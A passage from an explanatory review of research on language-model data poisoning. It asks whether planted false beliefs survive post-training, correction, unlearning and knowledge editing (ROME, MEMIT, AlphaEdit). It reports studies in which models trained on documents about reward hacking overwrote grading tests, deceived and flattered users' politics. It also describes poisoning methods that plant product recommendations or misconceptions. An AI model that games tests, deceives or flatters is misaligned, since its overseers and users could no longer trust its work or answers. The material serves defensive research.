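An experiment that Anthropic published in January 2025 offers a better comparison. It used no trigger, and the same documents affected several behaviours at once. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on two sets of generated documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. One set described a fictional Claude that always reward hacks, meaning it earns high scores in ways that defeat the purpose of the task, and the other described a Claude that never does. The documents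 discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it, so a model that changed its behaviour had to be acting on what the documents claimed.

The training was heavy, with about 150 million tokens in the first set of documents and 92 million in the second, repeated three times. In a base version of Claude Haiku, a small Claude model, reward hacking rose from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent after the first set and fell to 2.9 per cent after the second.

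Hu and colleagues then tried several kinds of post-training on separate copies. Their baseline was reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct answer format, which should leave other behaviour mostly unchanged. The more realistic methods were supervised training on conversations, and reinforcement learning for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, in which a preference model scores the answers. The table shows the effects after each method. All rows except the last show effects of the documents that portrayed Claude as a reward hacker.

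| Behaviour | After format-only training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the tests that grade its code | Attempts in 0.09% of cases, against 0.02% without the documents | Zero or within error of zero | Zero or within error of zero |
| Deception | Increased | No increase | No increase, except a rise in deceptive reasoning from 0.1% to 1.5% in one variant |
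| Reward hacking on everyday tasks | Increased | Slight increase, possibly due to chance | Slight increase, possibly due to chance |
| Reasoning about how to maximise reward | Increased | Increase of less than 1 point | Increase of less than 1 point in one variant |
| Political sycophancy | Increased | No significant effect with the production data | Some effect of one or other set of documents in every variant |

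The behaviours that disappeared are the ones a developer would most want to prevent, and ordinary safety data probably opposes them. The ones that remained are subtler, such as exaggerating a product's merits in a review or leaning towards a user's political opinions. A preference model may not penalise these, or may even reward them. This fits the argument about opposition, although the numbers are small. Attempts to overwrite the tests were so rare to begin with that post-training had little to remove.

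The remaining effects were much weaker than after format-only training, and they tended to be larger after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because supervised training uses outside examples, while reinforcement learning uses answers the model generates itself. DPO has the same problem when a model almost never gives the true answer. Hu and colleagues also expect that using supervised training and reinforcement learning in sequence, as a production pipeline would, would reduce the effects further.

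In an additional experiment, Hu and colleagues first gave models supervised training for helpfulness alone, after which all of them reasoned very little about reward. They then trained the models in a simple environment that reinforced reward hacking. Every model hacked more, but those that had earlier trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others. The documents still had some effect that the tests after supervised training had largely missed.

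None of the three evaluations tested what the models believed about Claude. A model could have lost the false belief that Claude always hacks its rewards, or kept it and learned to behave otherwise. The experiment is therefore good evidence about behavior that follows from planted claims, but only indirect evidence about whether the models still believe those claims.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested pre-training and alignment in sequence, with much more data than earlier work. It varied the pre-training text about AI systems, then put four versions of the model through identical SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. Both SFT and DPO included examples about safety. Afterwards, models pre-trained on favourable text about AI were still better aligned than the baselines. This study also measured behaviour rather than belief, but its result makes it harder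 to argue that influences from pre-training survive only because researchers use small or incomplete alignment stages.

### Preference training that weakens the poison and the model

One experiment did find that DPO reduced the effect of poison. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) poisoned the data used to teach a model to reason step by step. They altered the written reasoning in about 1 per cent of the examples but left the questions and final answers correct. The altered examples concerned one subject, and the effect appeared when users asked about another. The main attack made a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model recommend a particular product. In a variant closer to an implanted belief, the model learned a false idea, such as that a virtual private network gives users more anonymity than it does.

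False ideas were harder to plant than product recommendations. When the altered reasoning was about chemistry and the questions about online privacy, the recommendation appeared in 69 per cent of answers and the false idea in 22 per cent. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that a false idea has to compete with correct information from pre-training, while a recommendation does not. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. The rate of a planted misconception fell by 12 per cent as the limit on reasoning rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but the flawed reasoning returned at 4,096 tokens and above.

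They then tested two kinds of later training. In the 14-billion-parameter model, three more passes of fine-tuning on clean reasoning data lowered the attack's success rate only from 81 to 80 per cent. They tested DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, using 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematical problems. The success rate fell from 60 to 56 per cent after one pass through the data and to 51 per cent after two.

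The model also became less capable. Its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematical problems, fell from 63.8 to 51.2 per cent, and its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 32.0 to 30.3 per cent. In relative terms, its mathematics score fell by about 20 per cent, while the attack's success rate fell by 15 per cent. Chaudhari and colleagues believe that the preference data conflicted with the reasoning the model had learned earlier, so it unlearned useful and poisoned patterns together. Such general damage is a poor remedy because a developer would lose a good deal of ability for a small reduction in the poison's effect.

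Even that reduction is uncertain. Chaudhari and colleagues measured success on 100 test questions, and two such scores could differ by nine through chance alone. The success rates also suggest that this test used a product recommendation, because the success rate for planted misconceptions never exceeded 43 per cent in the experiments on the larger model. If so, the test measured DPO's effect on a planted habit, and its effect on a planted misconception remains untested.

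### Reinforcement learning after poisoning

None of these poisoning experiments includes the later stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have planted false facts in a model, applied either full RLHF or reasoning-focused reinforcement learning, and then measured whether the beliefs survived. A little-noticed study of this kind may exist, but the closest recent work measures something else.

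*The Missing Half* (2026) comes closest in design. It put Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through a simulated pre-training phase on a mixture of 100 documents, some of which contained background information tied to an invented company and model name. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a prompt that revealed only those names. The model behaved harmfully during this stage because of what it had learned from the documents, so the planted information still affected its choices. The experiment did not test whether the model retained the information after reinforcement learning.

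Two other studies give reasons to doubt that reinforcement learning would remove false beliefs as a side effect. Atmakuru and Goyal found that it strengthened false claims that models had generated in their own reasoning. A model with a planted belief would presumably repeat the claim whenever it reasoned about the subject, and rewarding a correct final answer could then strengthen the claim in the same way.

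*Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) found that models reproduced more of the real email addresses they had already memorised after training that rewarded correct answers to factual questions unrelated to email addresses. By the study's measure, recall rose from 0.5 to 5 per cent of the target addresses in Qwen3-8B and from 15.5 to 37 per cent in DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model. Qwen3-8B's recall of made-up addresses it had never seen stayed at zero, so the training had made stored material easier to retrieve and had not just encouraged guessing.

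Unlike an email address, a false claim about the area of Texas competes with a true one. If reinforcement learning makes stored facts in general easier to retrieve, it could do so for both the true figure and the planted one, and the model might remain just as likely to give the false figure.

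## Experiments that train a poisoned model on the correct facts

According to the SFT formula, targeted correction should work quickly, because every document that gives the right areas pushes the model's answer towards Texas. In experiments, it does for direct questions, but it works less well for tasks where the model has to use the corrected fact without being asked for it.

### How the guessing game works

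The most detailed evidence comes from Tian and Rizoiu's guessing game, which uses eight city cards and seven yes-or-no questions. The cards show a country's true capital, the false capital from the poisoned documents and six other capitals. Each question names four of the cards and asks whether the country's capital is among them. The model answers from memory, without seeing the full set of cards.

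Each card has a pattern of seven correct answers, and Tian and Rizoiu chose the groups of four so that any two cards' patterns differ in exactly four places. The rule picks the card whose pattern best matches the model's answers. If the model makes one mistake, its answers differ from the true card's pattern in one place and from every other pattern in at least three, so the rule still picks the true card.

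Four of the questions have different right answers for the true and false capitals, and the other three have the same right answer for both. The false card can win only if at least three of the first four answers favour it, or if two do and a tie-break goes its way. Picking a card at random would find the true capital 12.5 per cent of the time.

Each poisoned model has a clean counterpart, which started from the same weights and trained on the same rows of text with the true capital in place of the false one. Without this control, damage that any further training would cause could be mistaken for an effect of the false statements.

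Poisoned models favour the false capital in nearly every direct comparison, yet the rule picks it far less often. One reason may be that a model can often reach an answer without using the false fact. Tian and Rizoiu asked three poisoned 1.5-billion-parameter models for the currency or continent of a country's capital. When the models had to name the capital first, they gave the false city's currency or continent on 63 of 231 questions. When they gave only the final answer, they did so once. One model named Berlin as the capital of Chile and gave the euro as the currency, but answered "Chilean peso" when it did not have to name the city.

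### Further training that leaves the fact out

Before correcting the facts, Tian and Rizoiu tried replay, which is further training on clean text that mentions neither the true nor the false version. They trained poisoned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models for 2,048 updates on geography statements that left out the affected countries. Afterward, the models began their answers with the false city on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121, and the number rose in every run.

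The rise is surprising because the data no longer contained the false statements. Clean text on a related subject did not weaken the belief. Training on similar geography sentences may have made the models more likely to answer with a city name, and the false city was the one they had learned most recently.

Smaller tests on other models gave similar results. After training on fresh background text (replay), Llama-3.1-8B still asserted 11 of 12 false capitals when asked for a sentence about each country, and Gemma-2-9B asserted all 12. Replay therefore failed much as ordinary alignment training did. After training on the true capitals instead, both models answered the same direct question truthfully for all 12 countries.

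### Correcting facts that the poison had replaced

In their main correction experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced every true statement about 11 capitals with a false one. The false capitals formed a cycle, so each country received the capital of another country in the set. They repeated this three times with different sets of capitals. They then trained each poisoned model on data that stated the true capitals for 2,048 updates, or about 2.1 million tokens, and gave the clean counterparts the same correction.

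After the correction, the poisoned models favoured the true capital in 96.4 to 100 per cent of direct comparisons. But the rule found the true capital on only 10.8 per cent of their boards, slightly below chance, compared with 88.4 per cent of boards for the clean models given the same correction.

To separate the effect of correction from the effect of more training, Tian and Rizoiu also gave copies of every model an equal amount of replay. They then calculated

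Δ = (G_P,corr − G_P,replay) − (G_A,corr − G_A,replay)

G is game accuracy in per cent. P marks a model that was poisoned at the start, and A marks a clean one. The labels "corr" and "replay" show whether the model was then trained on correction text or on replay. The first bracket is the poisoned model's accuracy after correction minus its accuracy after the same amount of replay. The second bracket is the same difference for the clean model, which includes any harm the correction text does to a model that was never poisoned. Subtracting the second bracket from the first leaves the part of the change that depends on the earlier poisoning.

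Suppose a poisoned model scores 10 per cent after correction and 80 per cent after replay, while its clean counterpart scores 88 and 90 per cent respectively. The bracketed differences are then −70 and −2, so Δ is −68 percentage points. In the three actual runs, Δ was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4.

Δ has the same sign in all three runs, but its size varies a lot for so few runs. Every clean model stayed above 80 per cent, and every corrected poisoned model finished at or below 17.1 per cent. In the run with the smallest effect (Δ = −27.3), the poisoned model must therefore have scored below about 62 per cent after replay, so further training on neutral text had evidently damaged its play as well.

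### A lost skill, not a hidden belief

The details of the game suggest that the corrected models failed for some reason other than a surviving false belief. On 696 of 825 boards, they favoured the true capital in all five direct wordings and the rule still picked a wrong card. But it picked the *false* capital on only 25 of the 825 boards, far fewer than the roughly 103 expected from random picking.

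The models' answers had become almost uninformative. They answered "true" to 50.1 per cent of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0 per cent of the questions where it was not. Some questions put the true and false capitals on the same side, so a model that secretly believed the false capital would still have answered them correctly. The models got 39.1 per cent of these right, compared with 86.1 per cent for the corrected clean models.

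The poisoned models had also played well before the correction, with 81.1 to 93.5 per cent accuracy, so the correction destroyed an ability that had survived the poisoning. In the Texas example, the corrected model would name the right state but now divide the survey budget more or less at random. That is still a serious failure, but the remedy would be to preserve or retrain the skill, not to keep looking for the false belief.

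Tian and Rizoiu do not identify the mechanism. One possibility is that a cycle of swapped capitals forces the model to rearrange 11 connected facts at once, first in one direction and then in the other. Tian and Rizoiu propose next varying the pattern of false capitals, the amount of exposure and the presence of true statements.

### When true statements remained beside the false ones

In a second experiment, the poisoned data kept 465 true statements about each capital alongside 1,000 false ones. This is closer to training on web text, where a false claim about Texas would appear among many correct statements. After correction, the models favoured the true capital in 98.8 per cent of direct comparisons. Their decisions in the game were 82.7 per cent accurate, down from 88.8 per cent before correction. Δ ranged from −3.6 to +30.9 points, so the poisoning did not consistently harm the models.

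Some traces of the false capitals remained. The corrected poisoned models' typical margin in favour of the true capital was only about a third of that in the corrected clean models. When the prompt told them to use the false capital, the poisoned models chose it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the clean models. The false capital was evidently easier to elicit from a model that had once learned it, even though the model no longer preferred it.

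The two experiments differed in their target capitals, their replay text and the numerical precision of their scoring, as well as in the true statements that survived the poisoning. Tian and Rizoiu warn against attributing the contrast in how well the correction worked to the surviving statements alone. Several clean models in the second experiment also finished at or below 80 per cent in the game, which makes comparisons with them less reliable.

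### How far the correction result generalises

The evidence for the collapse in game accuracy comes from one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and one kind of fact. Tian and Rizoiu had planned to test three models on capitals, atomic numbers and US state postal abbreviations, for nine combinations. In six of them, the clean models could not play the game well enough at the start. In two of the remaining three, the clean models lost too much ability during later training, so a decline in the poisoned models could not be attributed to the poisoning.

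That loss can be severe, as it was in Llama-3.1-8B. In a separate test that required the model to reply with the letter A or B, a version that had been poisoned and then corrected gave no valid reply to any of 768 prompts. Versions trained only on true statements failed in the same way. Training a chat model on short, repetitive plain text had damaged its ability to follow the format, whether the text was true or false.

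Tian and Rizoiu trained a poisoned Gemma model on both the true capitals and fictional decision tasks. It then passed 47 of 48 factual tests, but it combined a correct fact with consistently correct decisions in only 3 of 24 cases, compared with 7 of 24 for a model trained on the facts alone. This was a single run, and unpoisoned models also failed.

The method of these experiments generalizes more safely than their results. A developer who corrects a model needs to test it on tasks that depend on the fact, and needs a clean model with the same training to distinguish the remaining effects of the poison from damage caused by the training itself. Commercial developers mix corrections with much more varied data, which might avoid the collapse, but these experiments did not test such a mixture.

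### A false number that fades and a false story that stays

Much misinformation is a story with several parts, unlike a single fact such as a country's capital. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Both the number and the accusation were wrong. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for a range of fire-related offences, in some cases only issuing a caution, and had charged 24 people over fires they allegedly lit deliberately.

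Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a small Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text. The corrected posts replaced the false ones from the start, so the study compares the effects of different training texts and does not test whether corrections can repair a model that has already learned the false claim. The false passages made up 1.76 per cent of the training tokens. Tian and Rizoiu then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, using 12 prompts that never supplied the false claim.

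Models trained on the false posts asserted in 15 of 36 answers that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the original figure of 183. Others reported 13 or 133 arrests, so an auditor who searched for 183 would have missed eight of the 15.

A further experiment varied the number and the accusation separately. When the passages said that 24 people had been arrested for arson, 58.3 per cent of answers repeated the claim about arrests, but none did when the passages said that 183 people had been *charged* over deliberately lit fires. The false claim depended on the wording, so correcting only the number would not have removed it.

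The models trained on false posts gave the false figure of 183 less often as training went on. When asked how many people had been charged, they answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies at an early checkpoint and in 3 of 48 at the end. Most of the early replies of 183 had changed to 133. Tian and Rizoiu also checked whether each reply was above or below two thresholds, 50 and 100, as a decision-maker might. The true figure, 24, is below both, but the number of wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 comparisons.

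Tian and Rizoiu's interpretation is that the model retained the gist that the number was large. The controls only partly support this. Models trained on neutral text also drifted towards 133 and produced 68 wrong outcomes, while those trained on corrected posts produced 48. None of the final models gave the correct figure of 24. The false posts made the decisions worse, but many of the errors occurred because the small model had never learned the number.

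In a follow-up test, putting the correct legal distinctions in the prompt removed the claim about arrests from all 12 answers. This protects a user as long as the prompt contains the information, but it doesn't change the weights.

### Fine-tuning, unlearning and retrieval compared

Fore, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models*, compared this kind of prompt-based help with two ways of changing the weights. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on false claims about climate change. The poisoned model sometimes answered with slogans such as "Global warming is a hoax". It also made less obvious errors, such as putting the rise in sea level since 1993 at 4.2 millimetres, when the real figure is about 100 millimetres. Its answers on unrelated subjects stayed about as accurate as before.

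They then tried four treatments. Retrieval looked up relevant true statements and added them to the prompt. Fine-tuning trained the model on true claims about the climate. The other two, gradient ascent and gradient difference, were unlearning methods, which trained the model to make the false climate claims less likely. Gradient difference also trained it on text that it should keep.

GPT-4-Turbo judged whether each answer matched or contradicted a reference answer. The last column of the table covers separate questions whose reference answers were false claims, so lower figures are better there.

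| Model | Matches the true answer | Contradicts the true answer | Matches the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 59.7% | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| Poisoned, no treatment | 31.4% | 41.6% | 37.8% |
| Retrieval | 59.4% | 22.7% | 26.4% |
| Fine-tuning on true claims | 59.2% | 17.6% | 22.3% |
| Gradient difference | 41.1% | 11.2% | 16.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.2% | 44.9% | 26.4% |

Fine-tuning on true claims brought the share of correct answers back to its original level, but the model still contradicted the truth nearly three times as often as it had before the poisoning. Gradient difference left fewer contradictions and fewer repeated falsehoods, but almost half of the model's answers neither matched nor contradicted the truth. Gradient ascent did not help on the questions with true answers.

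Fore and colleagues conclude that unlearning can work well against misinformation, although earlier research had found it ineffective at removing private information. They suggest that Llama 2 had learned accurate climate science in pre-training and could use it to give accurate answers once unlearning made the false claims less likely. Like preference training, unlearning would therefore do little for a model that had learned only the false claims.

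The first row is hard to compare with the others because the original model's answers averaged 159 tokens and the fine-tuned models' answers about 20. Fore and colleagues also tested only questions and answers, so a model that passed could still have had the problem that Tian and Rizoiu found in decisions. Fore's team planted the false claims by fine-tuning, and beliefs from pre-training may be harder to remove.

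### Training text that contradicts itself

Corrections can also do harm if the training text is inconsistent. The best evidence comes from the reverse procedure, training a model on invented facts to make it forget real ones. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and facts about 200 public figures.

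Each method's score is the amount it reduced accuracy on unrelated facts divided by the amount it reduced accuracy on the target facts. Plain training on invented facts scored 1.3 on the Llama model and 1.6 on the Mistral model, so it reduced accuracy more on unrelated facts than on the target facts. Gradient ascent scored 0.28 on Llama and 0.45 on Mistral.

Much of the trouble seems to come from invented facts that contradict each other. For example, one passage might say that Stephen King was born in Beijing and another that he was born in London. Ye and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients of pairs of passages, which depends on the same inner product as in the SFT formula. Nearly half of the pairs of invented passages pushed the weights in opposing directions, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs of true passages.

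When the researchers rewrote the invented passages to agree with one another, the opposing pairs almost disappeared and accuracy on the target facts fell from 48.8 to 37.6 per cent, as intended. A mixture in which 90 per cent of the passages were consistent did not have this benefit.

True facts agree with one another, so a correction should avoid most of this conflict. But developers often use a language model to write training documents in bulk, and some may contain mistakes. If the result also holds for corrections, even a small share of contradictory documents could weaken one.

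Ye and colleagues also found that models trained on invented facts began to make things up about other subjects. On a general test of hallucination, the share of reliable answers fell from 70.8 to 38.2 per cent for Llama and from 81.9 to 70.6 per cent for Mistral. Gradient ascent lowered the share by about 5 points in each model. The test is imperfect, since Llama models trained to refuse questions scored better than the original, apparently because refusing raised their scores.

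Still, the finding matters for repairing a poisoned model, because poisoning also trains a model on invented facts. The model might start fabricating facts about subjects that no false document mentioned, and there is no particular reason to expect that correcting only the known false claims would stop this.

### Rewarding factual accuracy

A developer without a list of false claims could check the model's answers against outside documents and reward the answers that the documents don't contradict. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, did this with reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models. For each prompt, their system retrieves web pages and uses another model to check whether anything in the answer contradicts them. An answer with no contradictions, including "I don't know", earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns 0.

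In the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9 to 37.5 per cent, and the share of wrong short answers fell from 60.6 to 27.6 per cent. DPO on pairs of more and less factual answers reduced these shares only to 53.4 and 57.2 per cent, and SFT on the most factual answers barely changed them. Reinforcement learning that rewarded general quality, as judged by a language model, increased false claims in long answers to 65.4 per cent. This supports the earlier suspicion that training a model to prefer generally good answers does not teach it to prefer true ones.

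Most of the improvement came from making fewer claims. The model's biographies went from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims stayed almost the same. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55.2 per cent of the time. When Chen and colleagues required it to guess, its accuracy hardly changed, from 20.2 to 20.6 per cent, so it had learned when to hold back but had not learned new facts.

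Chen and colleagues did not test poisoned models, but their set-up suggests that training would rarely reward the correct answer if a poisoned model almost never gave it. The algorithm samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer wrongly names California, all score 0, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the reward. With groups of eight, a model that names Texas 5 per cent of the time would give at least one correct answer in about a third of groups. At 0.1 per cent, it would do so in fewer than one group in a hundred.

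An occasional "I don't know" would also score higher than the false answer, so the model might learn to decline the question. That would protect users who ask directly, but it would not restore the correct belief. The check also depends on accurate sources. If the claim about California came from websites that the search still returns, the checker might find no contradiction.

Other versions of the idea depend even more on what the model already knows. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids retrieval by basing its reward on verified knowledge that the base model can already express. If poisoning had removed the true area of Texas from that knowledge, the reward would probably not cover it. However, *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that training on rare facts helped the model produce common facts that it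 had stored but could not previously recall. The same training might recover a true fact suppressed by a false one, but this has not been tested.

### Whether an overwritten fact can return

A model that gives corrected answers may still have the old belief in its weights, where later training might revive it. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested for this kind of problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They trained Llama 3 8B to forget unrelated facts it knew, such as the years of historical events. They then retrained it on four-fifths of those facts and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help in guessing the year of another, so if the model recovered the remaining answers, they must still have been in its weights.

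After each of the three forgetting methods, the model recovered at least 88 per cent of its original accuracy on facts learned in pre-training. One method trained the model on wrong answers, for example that the World Health Organization was founded in 1949 rather than 1948. Poisoning works in much the same way, so the result suggests that a model often retains the true fact after learning a false one. This may partly explain why correction restores direct answers so quickly.

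The same persistence could work against the developer. If a model learned in pre-training that California is larger, training on the true areas may suppress the belief without removing it. Someone who later trained the model on other planted claims from the same batch might restore the belief. However, the experiment overwrote true facts with false ones. Correcting a false belief might remove it more thoroughly, because the truth fits better with everything else the model has learned.

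Deeb and Roger also tested invented birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods, including training on wrong answers, worked much better on these, and the model recovered less than 35 per cent of its accuracy. Recent fine-tuning may be easier to reverse than pre-training. Deeb and Roger used only one set of fine-tuned facts, but if the pattern holds, experiments that plant a belief by fine-tuning and then correct it, such as Fore and colleagues' climate study, will overstate how well correction works against poison from pre-training.

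A model that has forgotten a fact may still be able to deduce it from related facts. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with relationships in invented families. None of the methods it tried could remove even a single fact so fully that the model could no longer deduce it, without also making the model less useful. A correction could fail in the same way if the poisoned documents also gave false areas for individual counties, because the model could add them up and arrive at the old answer.

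One experiment directly suggests that corrected beliefs can stay corrected. After training poisoned Llama and Gemma models on the true capitals, Tian and Rizoiu gave them another 512,000 tokens of text that mentioned none of the affected countries. Neither model gave a false capital in 48 factual tests. However, they did only one run per model, and they did not test whether retraining the models on some of the false capitals would bring back the others. Deeb and Roger's overwritten facts came back under that kind of retraining.

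## How knowledge editing rewrites a fact, and how well it corrects errors

In Tian and Rizoiu's main experiment, correcting 11 capitals took about 2,000 training updates and ruined an ability that had survived the poisoning. Knowledge editing is meant to avoid such damage by changing only a small part of the network.

### Where a model recalls a fact

Most of the methods in this section first locate the weights that seem to hold a fact and then edit them. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known one, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward component then processes each token separately. To find which components recall facts, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion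 parameters, three times on each of 1,000 factual statements.

The first run was normal, with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The second run added random noise to the subject, "The Space Needle", which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. The third run kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the normal run. Restoring the state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, feed-forward components accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6.

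Meng and colleagues infer that feed-forward components in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject at the last token of its name. Attention in later layers then carries that information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

### Writing one fact into a matrix

The feed-forward component ends with a weight matrix, W, which turns an input vector into an output vector. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which the input is a key, k, that identifies the subject, and the output is a value, v, that carries facts about that subject.

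To change a fact, ROME first finds the subject's key by averaging the inputs to W over 50 short random texts followed by the subject's name. It then searches for a value that would make the rest of the network give the new answer. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that the subject keeps its general character. No weights change during the search. ROME then computes the new matrix, W′, in a single step:

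W′ = W + L (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The residual, v − Wk, is the difference between the desired output and the current one. Meng and colleagues used Wikipedia text to estimate C, a matrix that summarises the keys already in use. Multiplying k by C⁻¹, the inverse of C, steers the change towards directions that existing keys rarely use. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so the denominator is a single number, and L is the residual divided by it. W′ maps k exactly to v while changing the outputs for existing keys as little as possible, measured by squared error.

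For a two-dimensional example, let C and W both be the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, and let k = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 0). The current output is (0.6, 0.8), so the residual is (0.4, −0.8). The denominator is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so L equals the residual. The new matrix has rows (1.24, 0.32) and (−0.48, 0.36), and multiplying it by k gives (1, 0), which equals v.

The edit also changes the output for every other key q, by the residual multiplied by

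(C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

In the example, this fraction is the inner product of q and k. Suppose k is the key for the question of whether Texas or California is larger, and a reworded version of the question has the key (0.8, 0.6). The inner product is 0.96, so the reworded question receives 96 per cent of the change. A request to divide a survey budget by land area might have a key whose inner product with k is only 0.1. Its output would move by (0.04, −0.08), a tenth of the change, which would probably be too little to alter the budget.

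The numbers are invented and real keys have thousands of dimensions, but the formula shows why an edit can change answers to reworded questions without correcting answers that depend on the fact. The edit has more effect on questions whose keys are similar to the edited fact's key, and a question that follows logically from the fact need not have a similar key. Even if the full change applied to the budget question, it was designed to produce the word "Texas", not a correct division of money.

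Edits also work in only one direction. In an example from Meng and colleagues, "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require two separate edits because the model starts from a different subject in each.

### Editing many facts at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023) extended ROME to large batches of facts in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. They report that it can handle 100 times as many edits as other approaches.

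*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the change to each layer as

Δ = (V − WK) Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

K and V hold the keys and desired values of all the new facts, one per column. ROME forces the matrix to reproduce the new value exactly, while MEMIT finds the best compromise between fitting the new facts and preserving the old ones, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains. In the two-dimensional example, MEMIT would move the output only halfway, to (0.8, 0.4). In practice, engineers give the new facts more weight than in this example, which makes the edits succeed more often but disturbs more of the model's other knowledge.

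*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this compromise by restricting the directions in which the matrix can change. It collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix, K₀, and finds the directions in which those keys have almost no component. A projection matrix, P, removes every other direction from the change, Δ. The projected change then satisfies ΔP K₀ = 0, so the edited matrix gives the same output as before for each of those keys. In sequential editing, where engineers insert facts one batch after another, AlphaEdit also penalises changes to the facts it has already inserted.

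Suppose the engineer in the two-dimensional example wants to protect a fact with the key (1, 0). ROME would move its output by (0.24, −0.48). A projected change with rows (0, 0.5) and (0, −1) leaves that output unchanged and still makes k map to (1, 0). (AlphaEdit also penalises large changes, which this calculation ignores.) But the reworded question, with key (0.8, 0.6), now receives 75 per cent of the change instead of 96. With only two dimensions, protecting an old fact makes the edit generalise less well. Real networks have many more dimensions, though a false belief whose key lay entirely within the protected directions could not be edited at all.

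In practice the protection is only approximate. Very few directions are completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused when its measured use falls below a small threshold. The protection also covers only the sampled facts, and a sample from Wikipedia will omit much of the information stored in a model.

### An editor that learns from examples

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) introduced MEND, which trains a second network to produce the edits. Fine-tuning a model on a single statement gives each weight matrix a gradient built from two kinds of vector, the layer's inputs and the error signals coming back from its output. The second network alters these vectors, which then combine to form the change to the matrix. Developers train this network in advance to make edits that take effect, carry over to rewordings and leave other answers unchanged.

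The editing network is trained to edit the original weights, so its edits become less reliable as those weights change. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) states that MEND gradually gets worse at editing and eventually can't edit at all. MALMEN, a later method of the same type, can edit thousands of facts at once.

### Scores on benchmark edits

Researchers usually score an edit in three ways. Efficacy, also called reliability, is how often the model gives the new answer when prompted with the wording used to make the edit. Generalisation, or the paraphrase score, is how often it does so when the prompt is reworded. Locality, or specificity, is the share of other facts that the edit leaves unchanged.

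Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 edits, to measure all three. Each edit replaces a true fact with a false one, for example by changing the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. For locality, they check that the model's answers about similar subjects, such as the physicist Robert Millikan, stay the same. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 edits, each made separately.

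| Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it after rewording | Similar subjects keep their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method to score well on all three measures, but its effect was weaker on rewordings. The new answer led the old one by an average of 97.9 percentage points in the original wording and 62.7 points in rewordings. The formula predicts a smaller lead in rewordings if reworded questions have similar but not identical keys.

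CounterFact tests the reverse of correction, since it replaces truths with falsehoods. This can be harder than correcting an error, because the editor has to override a fact the model has usually learned well. But the test is also lenient, because it checks whether the model prefers the new answer to the old one, and a model can do so without ever writing the new answer. The edited models also invented supporting details. After the edit to Pierre Curie's field, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues caution that even when an edit succeeds, a model may guess new facts that are plausible but false.

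### Consequences of an edited fact

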